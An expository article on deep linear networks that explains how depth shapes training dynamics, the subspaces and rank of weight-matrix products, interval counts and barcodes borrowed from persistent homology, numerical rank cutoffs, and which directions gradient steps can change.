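# Deep linear networks: how depth shapes the subspaces that weight matrices occupy

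## What a deep linear network is and why its learning can be analysed

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by sending it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights. In an ordinary network the layer then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry; a common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. A deep linear network is a network of this kind without the activation functions, so that only the matrix multiplications remain. For an input vector x its output is

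W_L ... W_2 W_1 x

and since a product of matrices is again a matrix, the whole network amounts to a single end-to-end map, W = W_L ... W_1.

Few people would build a deep linear network to make predictions, because linear regression does the same job with less trouble. Researchers study these networks because their separate matrices change during training in ways that a single matrix does not, and mathematicians can often describe those changes exactly. Saxe, in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, treats them as a controlled way to study depth. They can represent only linear functions, however many layers they have, so any effect of depth on their learning comes from the layering alone. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, add that nobody can fully understand how ReLU networks train without first understanding linear ones. Experiments are needed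 to show whether linear networks are also a good model of nonlinear ones.

Linear units had a poor reputation when Baldi and Hornik (1989) studied them in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, because several linear layers are always equivalent to a single one. They proved that with one hidden layer, the squared error has a single minimum, up to equivalent choices of weights, and all its other critical points are saddle points. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, then solved the equations of training for a special class of starting weights. More recently, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urged theorists to exhaust layered linear models before turning to activation functions. Wendin and Altafini (2025) surveyed the training equations in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (published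 in *SIAM Review* in 2026). Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compared the role of these networks in their field to that of the harmonic oscillator in physics.

### The network, its data and its training

L is the number of weight matrices. The network has L + 1 layers of units, numbered from 0 (the input) to L (the output), and the layers in between are the hidden layers. Layer l has width d_l, meaning that it holds d_l numbers, so W_l has d_l rows and d_(l-1) columns. Some authors count layers of units instead, so the "three-layer network" of Saxe and colleagues has L = 2. The upstream product W_(l-1) ... W_1 is the product of the matrices before W_l, and the downstream product W_L ... W_(l+1) is the product of those after it. Practical networks usually also add a constant to each unit. Baldi and Hornik point out that subtracting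 the averages from the data, or adding one unit with a fixed value, accounts for these constants.

Each training example pairs an input x with a desired output y. The squared loss is half the squared distance between y and Wx, averaged over the examples. Expanding the square shows that, apart from a constant, the loss depends on the data only through two matrices. These are the input covariance Σ_xx, which is the average of x x^T, and the input-output covariance Σ_yx, which is the average of y x^T, where T marks the transpose. They are covariances in the strict sense when the data have mean zero. Full-batch gradient descent therefore trains the network identically on any two data sets that share these matrices. If Σ_xx is invertible and the network can represent every matrix W, the best end-to-end map is the ordinary least-squares solution, Σ_yx times the inverse of Σ_xx.

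Most of the exact theory assumes whitened inputs, which means Σ_xx = I: the input coordinates have equal variance and no correlation with one another. The loss then becomes

½ ‖Σ_yx − W‖² + constant,

where ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. The data now enter only through the target map Σ_yx, and training is a matter of making a product of matrices approach a fixed matrix. Whitening is a common preprocessing step, but it does alter the problem. Gradient descent on whitened inputs generally takes a different path through the weights from gradient descent on the raw ones, even where both end at equivalent solutions.

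Gradient descent changes all the weights a little at a time, each in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight changes:

W_l ← W_l − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to W_l),

with a small step size η. As η shrinks to zero the jumps merge into a smooth curve, gradient flow, which obeys a differential equation and is much easier to handle. The idealisation has a cost. Saxe and colleagues found that for their special starting weights and a fixed learning rate, the continuous equations predict a training time that falls to zero as depth grows. Real steps have finite size, and the best step size shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Once they allowed for that, the predicted number of steps levelled off at a finite value, and so it did in their tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with networks of up to 100 layers.

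A small task serves as a running example. The inputs are the eight vectors (±1, ±1, ±1), all equally frequent. Each coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated, so the inputs are white. The desired output for (x_1, x_2, x_3) is (3x_1, x_2, 0), so the target map is diag(3, 1, 0), the 3-by-3 matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A network whose end-to-end map is zero has a loss of ½(9 + 1) = 5, and one that computes diag(3, 0, 0) has a loss of ½.

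### Rank, singular directions and the four subspaces

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. For example, the 2-by-3 matrix M with rows (3, 6, 6) and (4, 8, 8) takes in three numbers and outputs two, but both rows are multiples of (1, 2, 2), so every output is a multiple of (3, 4) and the rank is 1. Such a matrix splits both its input space and its output space into two perpendicular parts.

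| Subspace | Meaning | For M, spanned by | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row space | input directions M responds to | (1, 2, 2) | 1 |
| Null space | input directions M sends to zero | (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) | 2 |
| Column space | all the outputs M can produce | (3, 4) | 1 |
| Left null space | output directions orthogonal to everything M produces | (4, −3) | 1 |

For example, the input (3, 1, 2) is the sum of (1, 2, 2), which lies in the row space, and (2, −1, 0), which lies in the null space. M maps both (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) to (27, 36). No later matrix can recover the null-space part, because M gives the same output for inputs that differ only in that part. In *The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks*, Shewchuk and Bhattacharya (2024) start from this division into four subspaces, which the mathematician Gilbert Strang made central to elementary linear algebra,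 to divide up every layer of a network.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of terms σ u v^T, where v is an input direction, u is an output direction and σ is a positive strength. All the vectors have length 1, the v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. Each term takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ and outputs the result along u. M has one term, with v = (1, 2, 2)/3, u = (3, 4)/5 and σ = 15. In general, the number of terms equals the rank, the v's span the row space and the u's span the column space. The target map diag(3, 1, 0) has two terms, because it maps the first coordinate axis to itself with strength 3 and the second to itself with strength 1. These pairs of singular directions are the task directions, and the third axis counts as a task direction of strength zero.

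A matrix can have full rank and still act almost entirely along one pair of directions. Changing the 4 in M to a 5 raises the rank to 2, so the left null space disappears and the null space shrinks to the single direction (0, 1, −1). But the two strengths are about 15.3 and 0.56, so the first pair of directions still dominates. This matters in practice because random starting weights have full rank with probability one, as Baldi and Hornik note. In the theory, the statement that a trained layer occupies few directions often means that the remaining strengths are small, not exactly zero.

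### What depth changes and what it leaves alone

The end-to-end map W of a deep linear network has rank at most r, the smallest of all the layer widths, including the input and output. This is because a product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, and the rank of a factor cannot exceed the width of the layers on either side of it. The network can compute every matrix within that limit. W_1 can measure the input along each right singular vector v and store the results in separate hidden units, the middle layers can copy them, and W_L can scale each by its singular value σ and write it along the matching left singular vector u. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, call a network "filling" if this limit excludes nothing, which holds when no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Adding layers to a filling network gives it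 no new functions, because it can already compute every linear map from its input to its output.

A bottleneck does exclude some functions. With one hidden unit, the network for the running task can reach only matrices of rank 1 or less. These form a set of dimension 5 inside the 9-dimensional space of 3-by-3 matrices, according to the formula that Trager and colleagues quote, r(m + n − r) for m-by-n matrices of rank at most r. The set is also not convex, because it contains diag(2, 0, 0) and diag(0, 2, 0) but not their average, diag(1, 1, 0). The network's best solution to the task is diag(3, 0, 0), which leaves a loss of ½. Two hidden units are enough to bring the loss to zero.

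Depth changes the path training takes through the set of functions a network can represent, even when it leaves the set itself unchanged. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with weights w_1 and w_2 and a target of 1. Its output w_2 w_1 x is linear in x. Its loss, ½(1 − w_2 w_1)², is convex in each weight when the other is fixed, but not in both together. The weights (w_1, w_2) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0, so a convex loss would be at most 0 at their midpoint, (0, 0), but the loss there is ½.

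Under gradient flow the two weights obey

dw_1/dt = w_2 (1 − w_2 w_1), dw_2/dt = w_1 (1 − w_2 w_1),

whereas a single weight w doing the same job obeys dw/dt = 1 − w. Each of the two weights sets the pace for the other, an effect that Nam and colleagues call the dynamical feedback principle. It makes the speed of learning depend on how the weights share out their product. Suppose the end-to-end map starts at 0.01. The single weight begins to move at a rate of 0.99. With w_1 = w_2 = 0.1 the product begins to move at about 0.02, fifty times more slowly. With w_1 = 2 and w_2 = 0.005 the product is again 0.01, yet it moves at about 3.96, four times faster than the single weight. All three systems compute the same function at the start, and nothing in that function reveals how fast each will learn.

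At (0, 0) both rates are zero, so training that starts there stays there. This point is a saddle, since the loss falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. It is an artefact of the factorisation, because the weights w_1 = 0 and w_2 = 1 compute the same zero map, yet from there w_1 begins to grow at once. Trager and colleagues call such stationary points "spurious" and call those that come from the geometry of the reachable maps "pure".

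Larger networks have many saddles, but Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that with the squared loss, for any depth and any widths, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. Some saddles become flatter with depth. With three scalar weights, the loss near the origin is roughly ½ − w_3 w_2 w_1, so all its second derivatives vanish at the origin and a small displacement barely lowers it. Trager and colleagues showed that in filling networks every local minimum is global for any smooth convex loss, but that when a bottleneck restricts the rank, smooth convex losses other than the squared loss can produce many local minima that are not global.

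### What removing the nonlinearity buys

Taking out the activation functions makes four things possible that ordinary networks do not allow, at least not in this form.

Each linear layer has one set of four subspaces, which is the same for every input and changes during training only when the weights do. A ReLU layer has no single null space, because the directions it discards depend on the input. If its weight matrix is the 2-by-2 identity, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), discarding the second coordinate, and (−1, 1) into (0, 1), discarding the first.

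The layers also share a single error matrix, which appears in all L coupled learning equations of an L-layer network. With whitened inputs, this matrix is the target map minus the end-to-end map, E = Σ_yx − W. In the equations of Saxe and colleagues, the rate of change of W_l is E multiplied on the left by the transpose of the downstream product and on the right by the transpose of the upstream product. In a nonlinear network, the error and the pattern of active units vary from example to example, and no single matrix can replace them.

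The choice of hidden coordinates does not affect the end-to-end map. For any invertible matrix C of the right size, replacing W_1 with C W_1 and W_2 with W_2 C^(-1) leaves the product unchanged because C^(-1) cancels C, as Baldi and Hornik noted. An activation function between the two layers would prevent this cancellation for most choices of C. Analysts use this freedom to pick hidden coordinates that simplify a calculation, but a change of coordinates can change how the network trains. In the scalar example, going from weights of 0.1 and 0.1 to 2 and 0.005 is a change of coordinates with C = 20, and it speeds up learning two hundredfold. Wendin and Altafini show that orthogonal changes of coordinates, which only rotate or reflect, do not have this effect. If one is applied to the starting weights, training follows the same path as before, expressed in the new coordinates.

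With suitable data and starting weights, finally, the matrix equations fall apart into scalar ones. Let the inputs be white, and let the target map have the decomposition U S V^T, with U and V orthogonal and S diagonal. Start a network with L = 2 from

W_1 = R D_1 V^T and W_2 = U D_2 R^T,

where D_1 and D_2 are diagonal and R is any orthogonal matrix. In the product R^T meets R and cancels, so W = U D_2 D_1 V^T and the error is U (S − D_2 D_1) V^T. Putting this into the equation for W_1 gives

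dW_1/dt = W_2^T E = R D_2 (S − D_2 D_1) V^T.

Like W_1, the right-hand side is a product of R, a diagonal matrix and V^T. The singular directions therefore stay fixed, and only the diagonal entries change. The same is true of W_2.

For the running task U, V and R can all be the identity (this sketch takes a hidden layer of width 3). The two layers then start as diag(a_1, a_2, a_3) and diag(b_1, b_2, b_3) and remain diagonal for good. Each pair obeys

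da_i/dt = b_i (s_i − a_i b_i), db_i/dt = a_i (s_i − a_i b_i),

with s_1 = 3, s_2 = 1 and s_3 = 0. Eighteen coupled equations, one for each weight, have become three separate copies of the two-weight example. Stronger directions then learn sooner if all the pairs start from the same small value.

This starting point builds the task's singular directions into the weights before training begins, which random initialisation will not do. Saxe and colleagues argue that this limits the analysis less than it appears to. In their simulations, the formulas derived from this special start closely matched the behaviour of networks that began from small random weights.

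### The equations stay nonlinear

The learning problem is still nonlinear. With one hidden layer and whitened inputs, the rate of change of each weight contains products of three weights, and with L matrices it contains products of up to 2L − 1 weights. In linear regression, the path from a mixture of two starting points is the same mixture of their two paths, but this does not hold for deep linear networks. From general starting weights, the task directions also interfere with one another, because the error in one direction changes weights that carry another. Saxe and colleagues give this interference as the reason exact solutions from arbitrary starting weights are hard to find.

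The singular value decomposition describes a single matrix completely, but as Wendin and Altafini stress, it does not extend well to products. Suppose W_1 = diag(2, 1). If W_2 is also diag(2, 1), the product is diag(4, 1), but if W_2 is diag(1, 2), the product is diag(2, 2). Each layer has singular values 2 and 1 in both cases. The products differ because the end-to-end map also depends on how the output directions of one layer align with the input directions of the next, which the singular values do not specify.

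## Tracing which directions pass through the layers and which are lost

The rank of a product of matrices, like its strengths, depends on how the factors fit together. In a network with two weight matrices, the factors meet in the hidden layer. The column space of W_1 and the null space of W_2 both lie in that layer's d_1-dimensional space and may overlap. Anything in the overlap reaches the hidden layer and goes no further, so

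rank(W_2 W_1) = rank(W_1) − dim(col W_1 ∩ null W_2),

where col and null stand for the column space and the null space, and ∩ for their overlap.

In the running task, the target map is diag(3, 1, 0). Suppose the network has three hidden units and W_1 = diag(1, 1, 0), which copies x_1 and x_2 into the first two hidden units and leaves the third at zero. If W_2 = diag(3, 1, 0), the network computes the target exactly. Changing W_2 so that its second output copies the third hidden unit instead of the second preserves its rank, singular values and column space. But its null space is now the second hidden axis, where W_1 puts x_2, so the end-to-end map becomes diag(3, 0, 0), which has rank 1 instead of 2.

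A list of the four subspaces of each matrix, with their dimensions, therefore does not settle the rank of the product until someone compares the column space of W_1 with the null space of W_2. The dimensions do set a limit. Sylvester's inequality states that

rank(W_1) + rank(W_2) ≤ d_1 + rank(W_2 W_1).

Here 2 + 2 ≤ 3 + rank(W_2 W_1), so the product must have rank 1 or 2, and the two versions of W_2 show that both can happen.

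### The Fundamental Theorem of Linear Neural Networks

In a deeper network, a direction can disappear at any of several layers. An input that W_1 sends to zero stays at zero, so the null spaces of W_1, W_2 W_1 and so on up to W each contain the one before. Each input direction that the network loses is therefore sent to zero at a specific layer. Hidden layers also have directions that no input can reach through the earlier matrices, although some later matrices may still map those directions to nonzero values.

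Shewchuk and Bhattacharya found a decomposition that accounts for all of these directions together. In 2024 they proposed it as a candidate for a "Fundamental Theorem of Linear Neural Networks", in a heading that ended with a question mark. In their 2026 paper for the Symposium on Computational Geometry, they removed the question mark and traced the theorem to persistent homology, an older field.

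The theorem splits every unit layer into subspaces, each labeled by the layer i where its directions first appear and the layer k where they are last present. All input directions first appear at layer 0. At a later layer i, the new directions are those independent of everything W_i can produce. A direction is last present at layer k if W_(k+1) sends it to zero, or if k is the output layer. Each matrix between layers i and k may stretch or tilt the subspace but preserves its dimension.

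To put this in symbols, let r(i, k) be the rank of the partial product W_k ... W_(i+1), which takes layer i to layer k. By convention r(j, j) is the width d_j, and r(i, k) is zero if i = −1 or k = L + 1, as if a zero matrix stood before the input and another after the output. These (L + 1)(L + 2)/2 numbers, for 0 ≤ i ≤ k ≤ L, form the network's rank list. The interval count for layers i to k is

n(i, k) = r(i, k) − r(i−1, k) − r(i, k+1) + r(i−1, k+1).

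According to the theorem, each layer j has subspaces A_j(i, k), one for every i ≤ j ≤ k, with these properties:

- A_j(i, k) has dimension n(i, k), whichever layer j between i and k one looks at.
- Every vector in layer j is a sum of one vector from each of that layer's subspaces, in exactly one way.
- W_j maps A_(j−1)(i, k) onto A_j(i, k) if k ≥ j, and to zero if k = j − 1.

The counts also give back the ranks:

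r(i, k) = the sum of n(s, t) over all s ≤ i and t ≥ k.

This reverse formula is easier to understand. The partial product from layer i to layer k keeps exactly the directions present at both layers, and its rank is the number of them. The count formula then follows by subtraction. The difference r(i, k) − r(i−1, k) is the number of directions that first appear at layer i and last at least until layer k, since the subtraction removes those already present at layer i − 1. The difference r(i, k+1) − r(i−1, k+1) is the number that first appear at layer i and last at least until layer k + 1. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the number of directions that first appear at layer i and are last present at layer k.

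The subspaces come from overlaps like the one between col W_1 and null W_2. At layer j, the overlap of the column space of W_j ... W_(i+1) and the null space of W_(k+1) ... W_(j+1) contains the vectors that can come from layer i and do not last beyond layer k. Some of these could also have come from layer i − 1, and some do not last beyond layer k − 1. The subspace A_j(i, k) is what must be added to those two smaller parts to make up the whole overlap. For a network with a single matrix, this gives the familiar four subspaces, where n(0, 0) is the dimension of the null space, n(1, 1) is the dimension of the left null space, and n(0, 1) is the shared dimension of the row space and the column space.

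An interval count cannot be negative, because it is the dimension of a subspace. Written in terms of ranks, this is an inequality that Ferdinand Georg Frobenius proved in 1911, and Sylvester's inequality is a special case of it. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya considered calling the counts "Frobenius slacks", because each one is the difference between the two sides of the inequality.

Algebraists already knew this decomposition in another form. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, derive it from Gabriel's theorem, a result about diagrams of vector spaces joined by linear maps. For a chain of spaces, the theorem breaks any sequence of matrices into the simplest possible pieces. Each piece is a single number that the matrices copy unchanged from layer i to layer k, and n(i, k) is the number of pieces of that type. Two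 networks with the same widths therefore have the same counts exactly when changing coordinates in every layer, including the input and output, can turn the weights of one network into those of the other.

The counts therefore contain everything about the weights that does not depend on coordinates, but they leave out strengths and angles. A direction that passes through the whole network with strength 3 and one that passes with strength 0.003 each add 1 to n(0, L). The result also depends on the layers forming a chain. If a layer feeds back into itself, as when a network applies one square matrix repeatedly, ranks no longer determine the weights up to a change of coordinates. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi point out that even a single space with a loop has infinitely many types.

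### A network with widths 7, 8 and 9

Consider a network with seven inputs, eight hidden units and nine outputs, in which W_1 has rank 3, W_2 has rank 2 and their product W has rank 1. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya use this rank list to illustrate their notation. The simplest weights that fit it contain only zeros and ones. W_1 copies the first three inputs into the first three hidden units and ignores the other four inputs. W_2 copies the first hidden unit to the first output and the fourth to the second output, so only the first input reaches the output layer.

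The ranks alone determine the interval counts. The last three columns of the table show how many directions each interval contributes to each layer.

| First appears at layer | Last present at layer | Interval count | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| 0 | 0 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 4 | | 4 | |
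| 2 | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 | | | 7 |
| Width | | | 7 | 8 | 9 |

One input direction passes through both layers to the output. Two more reach the hidden layer, where W_2 maps them to zero, and W_1 maps the remaining four to zero. The hidden layer also has one direction that W_2 would pass to the output but W_1 never produces. Four other hidden directions are unused, since W_1 does not produce them and W_2 maps them to zero. W_2 never produces seven of the nine output directions. In the weights made of zeros and ones, the second and third hidden units carry the two inputs that W_2 maps to zero, the fourth is the one that W_2 would pass on, and the fifth to eighth are unused.

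The ranks of W_1 and W_2 alone do not fully determine these four counts. If the product had rank 2, two directions would run from end to end, one would reach the hidden layer and stop there, no unfilled direction would lead to the output, and five hidden directions would be idle. If the product had rank 0, the counts would be 0, 3, 2 and 3, in the same order.

### Barcodes

A barcode shows the counts as horizontal bars, one for each direction, running from the layer where the direction first appears to the layer where it is last present. The 7-8-9 network has 19 bars. One spans all three layers, two cover layers 0 and 1, one covers layers 1 and 2, and the other fifteen are single points. The number of bars at a layer is its width, and the number of bars that cover both layer i and layer k is the rank r(i, k).

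Barcodes come from persistent homology, a method for finding the shape of a cloud of data points. The analyst joins all points that lie within some distance of one another, fills in the triangles and larger clusters, and then gradually increases the distance. Holes open and close as the distance grows, and each gets a bar from the distance at which it opens to the distance at which it closes. Ghrist's *Barcodes* gives the example of points scattered over a flat ring, where small gaps between the points soon close but the large hole in the middle lasts much longer.

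At each distance, the holes of a given dimension define a vector space, and increasing the distance gives a linear map from that space to the next. A deep linear network is also a chain of vector spaces and linear maps, although Shewchuk and Bhattacharya note that persistent homology usually uses arithmetic modulo 2 instead of real-valued weights. Ghrist quotes a theorem of Carlsson and Zomorodian that the rank of the map between two stages equals the number of bars that span both, which is the reverse formula above. The count formula is also standard in persistent homology. *Interval Multiplicities of Persistence Modules* (2024) describes it as an alternating sum of ranks, and adds that data with several parameters, instead of a single distance, generally do not split into intervals.

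In a network, a short bar describes a property of the weights, and there can be many short bars simply because the layers are wide and the matrices have low rank. The usual interpretation in data analysis, which treats long bars as signal and short ones as noise, therefore does not apply.

Barcodes become more useful as depth increases, because the rank list grows quickly and is hard to interpret. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya give an example with four matrices and widths 4, 7, 10, 9 and 6, counting from the input. Two of the four input directions reach the output. W_2 discards a third, and W_4 discards the fourth. Three other directions first appear at layer 2, pass through W_3 and end at W_4, so they connect to neither the input nor the output. The rank of W_3 W_2 is the number of bars that cover both layer 1 and layer 3. There are four: the two that run from input to output, the input direction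 that lasts until layer 3, and one direction that first appears at layer 1 and continues to the output.

Networks that compute the same map can have different barcodes. In another of Shewchuk and Bhattacharya's examples, all three weight matrices are diag(1, 0). Replacing W_2 and W_3 with the identity leaves the end-to-end map at diag(1, 0). In the original network, the second unit of each layer is a separate bar of length zero. After the replacement, the second hidden unit of layer 1 starts a bar that runs to the output. Gradient descent can raise the rank of the map when it starts from the second set of weights, but not when it starts from the first.

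### Oblique subspaces and the transposed network

Unlike the row space and null space of a single matrix, the subspaces A_j(i, k) need not be perpendicular, and sometimes no perpendicular choice exists. For example, in a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, let W_1 send x to (x, 0) and W_2 send (h_1, h_2) to h_1 − h_2. W_1, W_2 and their product W_2W_1 all have rank 1, so one direction runs from input to output and one hidden direction is idle. In the hidden layer, the direction that runs through must be a multiple of (1, 0), because it lies in the column space of W_1. The idle direction must be a multiple of (1, 1), because it lies in the null space of W_2, so the two meet at 45 degrees.

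The count n(1, 2) includes an unfilled direction only if it leads to an output that the filled directions cannot produce. The vector (0, 1) fails this test, although W_1 never fills it and W_2 responds to it. It equals the idle direction (1, 1) minus (1, 0), and W_2 maps (1, 1) to zero, so (0, 1) can only produce an output that the input already reaches through (1, 0). The count is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and pairing (1, 0) with (0, 1) because they are orthogonal would wrongly suggest an unused route to the output.

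Other networks allow a choice of subspaces. In the 7-8-9 network, the two hidden directions that W_2 discards are fixed, because they make up the overlap of col W_1 and null W_2. The hidden direction that runs from end to end can be the first hidden axis, but it can also be the sum of the first and second axes, since W_2 sends the second to zero. Choosing the sum changes the matching input direction from the first input axis to the sum of the first two. The dimensions are the same for every valid choice.

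The transposed network, W^T = W_1^T ... W_L^T, runs from the output back to the input and has its own decomposition. Its subspaces B_j(i, k) start at layer k and end at layer i. W_j^T maps B_j(i, k) onto B_(j−1)(i, k) if j > i, and to zero if j = i. These subspaces generally differ from those of the forward network, but B_j(i, k) has the same dimension as its forward counterpart, n(i, k). Shewchuk and Bhattacharya write that this surprised them, although it comes to seem inevitable, because transposing any factorization of W gives a factorization of W^T.

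Each choice of the A subspaces has a matching choice of the B subspaces, in which B_j(i, k) consists of the vectors perpendicular to every A subspace of layer j except A_j(i, k). If the columns of a square matrix J_j are basis vectors for the A subspaces of layer j, then the columns of its inverse transpose are basis vectors for the B subspaces. In the small example, J_1 has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its inverse transpose has columns (1, −1) and (0, 1).

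These new vectors can be used to separate a hidden vector into its parts. The dot product of (5, 2) with (1, −1) is 5 − 2 = 3, and its dot product with (0, 1) is 2, so (5, 2) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 2 times (1, 1). W_2 outputs 3, the size of the part that passes through. The transposed network also matters for training, because the learning equations contain the same transposes.

The matrices J_j also simplify the weights if, wherever a subspace continues from one layer to the next, its basis vectors in the next layer are the images of those in the layer before. Each product J_j^(-1) W_j J_(j−1) then contains only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. The 7-8-9 network whose weights are zeros and ones already has this form. This change of coordinates turns every other network with the same rank list into that network, except possibly for the order of the units.

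### Finding the counts for trained weights

To compute the barcode for an actual set of weights, one forms all L(L + 1)/2 partial products, including the single matrices, and computes their singular values. One then chooses a cutoff, which is the only step that is not routine, and takes the number of singular values above it as each product's rank. The count formula gives the barcode from these ranks.

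Software's default cutoffs for singular values are meant to remove rounding errors. In version 1.13 of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, the default is the product of the largest singular value, the larger dimension of the matrix and the machine epsilon (about 2 × 10^(-16) in double precision). This is too small to remove the remnants of the random start that trained weights usually contain. As Shewchuk and Bhattacharya observe, a tiny change to the weights can raise the ranks of partial products but cannot lower them, so these remnants push the ranks upwards.

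Suppose that every nonzero strength in the 7-8-9 network is 1, and that each matrix also contains a random remnant whose largest singular value is 0.001. The default cutoff is then about 2 × 10^(-15), so the computed ranks of W_1, W_2 and W are 7, 8 and 7 instead of 3, 2 and 1. The resulting barcode has seven directions running from the input to the output, when in practice there is one, and it has no discarded or idle directions.

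The size of the remnants indicates a better cutoff. If E_1 and E_2 are the remnants, the computed product differs from the intended one by

W_2 E_1 + E_2 W_1 + E_2 E_1,

which has a largest singular value of at most 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.000001. An error of that size cannot move any singular value of the product by more than about 0.002. Any cutoff between 0.0021 and 0.99 therefore gives the correct ranks for all three matrices. With larger weights or more layers the errors in the products grow, and the cutoff for a product may have to be higher than the cutoff for a single layer.

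The product needs its own cutoff, even if each matrix is first cleaned by setting its small singular values to zero. Cleaning restores the ranks of W_1 and W_2 to 3 and 2, but the remnants have also slightly tilted the column space of W_1 and the row space of W_2. The product of the cleaned matrices therefore generally has rank 2, with a second strength of about 0.002. Without a cutoff on the product, the barcode omits the hidden direction that W_2 would pass on but W_1 does not fill, and wrongly shows a second direction running from end to end.

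A cutoff that is too high causes the opposite mistake. Let W_1 and W_2 both be diag(1, 0.1, 0), so that their product is diag(1, 0.01, 0). Two directions pass through this network, one of them weakly. With a cutoff of 0.05, the computed ranks of W_1, W_2 and their product are 2, 2 and 1. The miswired network for the running task, in which W_2 ignored the hidden unit that held x_2, has the same ranks. The barcode would therefore appear to show a break between the layers, although they line up perfectly and the signal is only weak. JAX, another Python library, sets its cutoff relative to each matrix's largest singular value, but that makes no difference here because this value is 1 for all three matrices. Depth makes the problem worse, since with six such layers the second strength would be one millionth.

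Some of these errors produce a negative count, which no set of weights can have. Without the third coordinate, the same example has only two hidden units, and the ranks 2, 2 and 1 give n(1, 1) = 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give a longer example with widths 5, 6, 5 and 6, in which W_2 has rank 3, W_3 has rank 4 and W_3 W_2 has rank 2. Lowering the rank of W_3 W_2 to 1 makes the count for layer 2 alone 5 − 4 − 3 + 1 = −1. Errors are harder to detect this way in wide layers, because a wrong rank can lower the number of idle directions without making it negative. This is why the wrong ranks above produced no negative count when the example had three hidden units.

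Checking that the counts add up to the layer widths catches only arithmetic errors. It does not help in choosing the cutoff, because the ranks cancel in the sum and the total is correct even if every rank is wrong.

For measured data, NumPy's documentation recommends a cutoff close to the measurement uncertainty, and notes that the best choice depends on what the user plans to do with the matrix. For trained weights, it is sensible to compute the barcode over a wide range of cutoffs and trust it if it stays the same across most of that range. This works when every partial product has a clear gap between its large and small singular values. If the singular values decline smoothly instead, the barcode depends on an arbitrary choice of cutoff, and it is better to report the singular values.

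## Finding which directions a gradient step can change

A barcode describes a network's weights at one moment. The upstream and downstream products that determine the barcode also limit the directions in which each gradient descent step can change those weights.

### The gradient for one layer

Let P be the upstream product W_(l-1) ... W_1 and Q the downstream product W_L ... W_(l+1), so that W = Q W_l P. For the first layer P is the identity, and for the last layer Q is. If W_l changes by a small matrix Δ, the end-to-end map changes by QΔP. To first order, the squared loss falls by the average over the training examples of

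(y − Wx)^T Q Δ P x.

This number is also what one gets by multiplying each entry of Δ by the matching entry of Q^T (y − Wx) x^T P^T and adding up the results. For a change of a given size, the loss therefore falls fastest when Δ is proportional to the average of that matrix, which is Q^T (Σ_yx − W Σ_xx) P^T. Now let W* be a least-squares solution, meaning that W* Σ_xx = Σ_yx. One always exists, even if Σ_xx is not invertible. With the error E = W* − W, a step of gradient descent is

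W_l ← W_l + η Q^T E Σ_xx P^T.

E equals Σ_yx − W when the inputs are white. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2017), in *Global Optimality Conditions for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same formula for a loss summed over the examples.

The two outer factors limit the update. Its columns are combinations of the columns of Q^T, so they lie in the row space of the downstream product. Its rows are combinations of the rows of P^T, so they lie in the column space of the upstream product. A step can therefore only make W_l respond to directions that some input already reaches and produce directions that already affect the output. The rank of the update is also at most the rank of each factor. If the running task had hidden layers of 1,000 units, one step could change all million entries of a matrix between two of them, but the change would have rank at most 3.

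The miswired network for the running task shows both limits. W_1 puts x_2 in the second hidden unit, but the second output copies the third hidden unit, so the error is diag(0, 1, 0). The update for W_1 is W_2^T E, which has a single nonzero entry and starts to send x_2 to the third hidden unit. The update for W_2 is E W_1^T, which starts to connect the second hidden unit to the second output. After one step with η = 0.1, each change adds 0.1 to the missing entry of the end-to-end map, bringing it to 0.2.

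### Hidden directions that stay unused

Let u be a direction in hidden layer l that is orthogonal to everything W_l produces and that W_(l+1) sends to zero. In symbols, u^T W_l = 0 and W_(l+1) u = 0. Gradient descent never changes either fact:

- The update for W_l has its columns in the row space of W_L ... W_(l+1). This product sends u to zero, because W_(l+1) does, so the columns are orthogonal to u and u^T W_l stays at zero.
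- The update for W_(l+1) has its rows in the column space of W_l ... W_1. Everything in that space is orthogonal to u, so W_(l+1) u stays at zero.

The argument does not depend on the step size, the data or the loss, so u is a frozen direction.

A network with two weight matrices, three inputs, three outputs and eight hidden units must have at least two hidden directions that neither matrix uses. The column space of W_1 and the row space of W_2 each have dimension at most 3, so together they span at most six of the eight hidden dimensions. This follows from the shapes of the matrices, so it holds at every step of any training method. Under gradient descent, the same two directions also stay unused throughout training. Rotating the hidden coordinates does not affect how the network trains, so one can rotate these directions onto two of the units and delete those units. The network therefore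 trains exactly like one with six hidden units.

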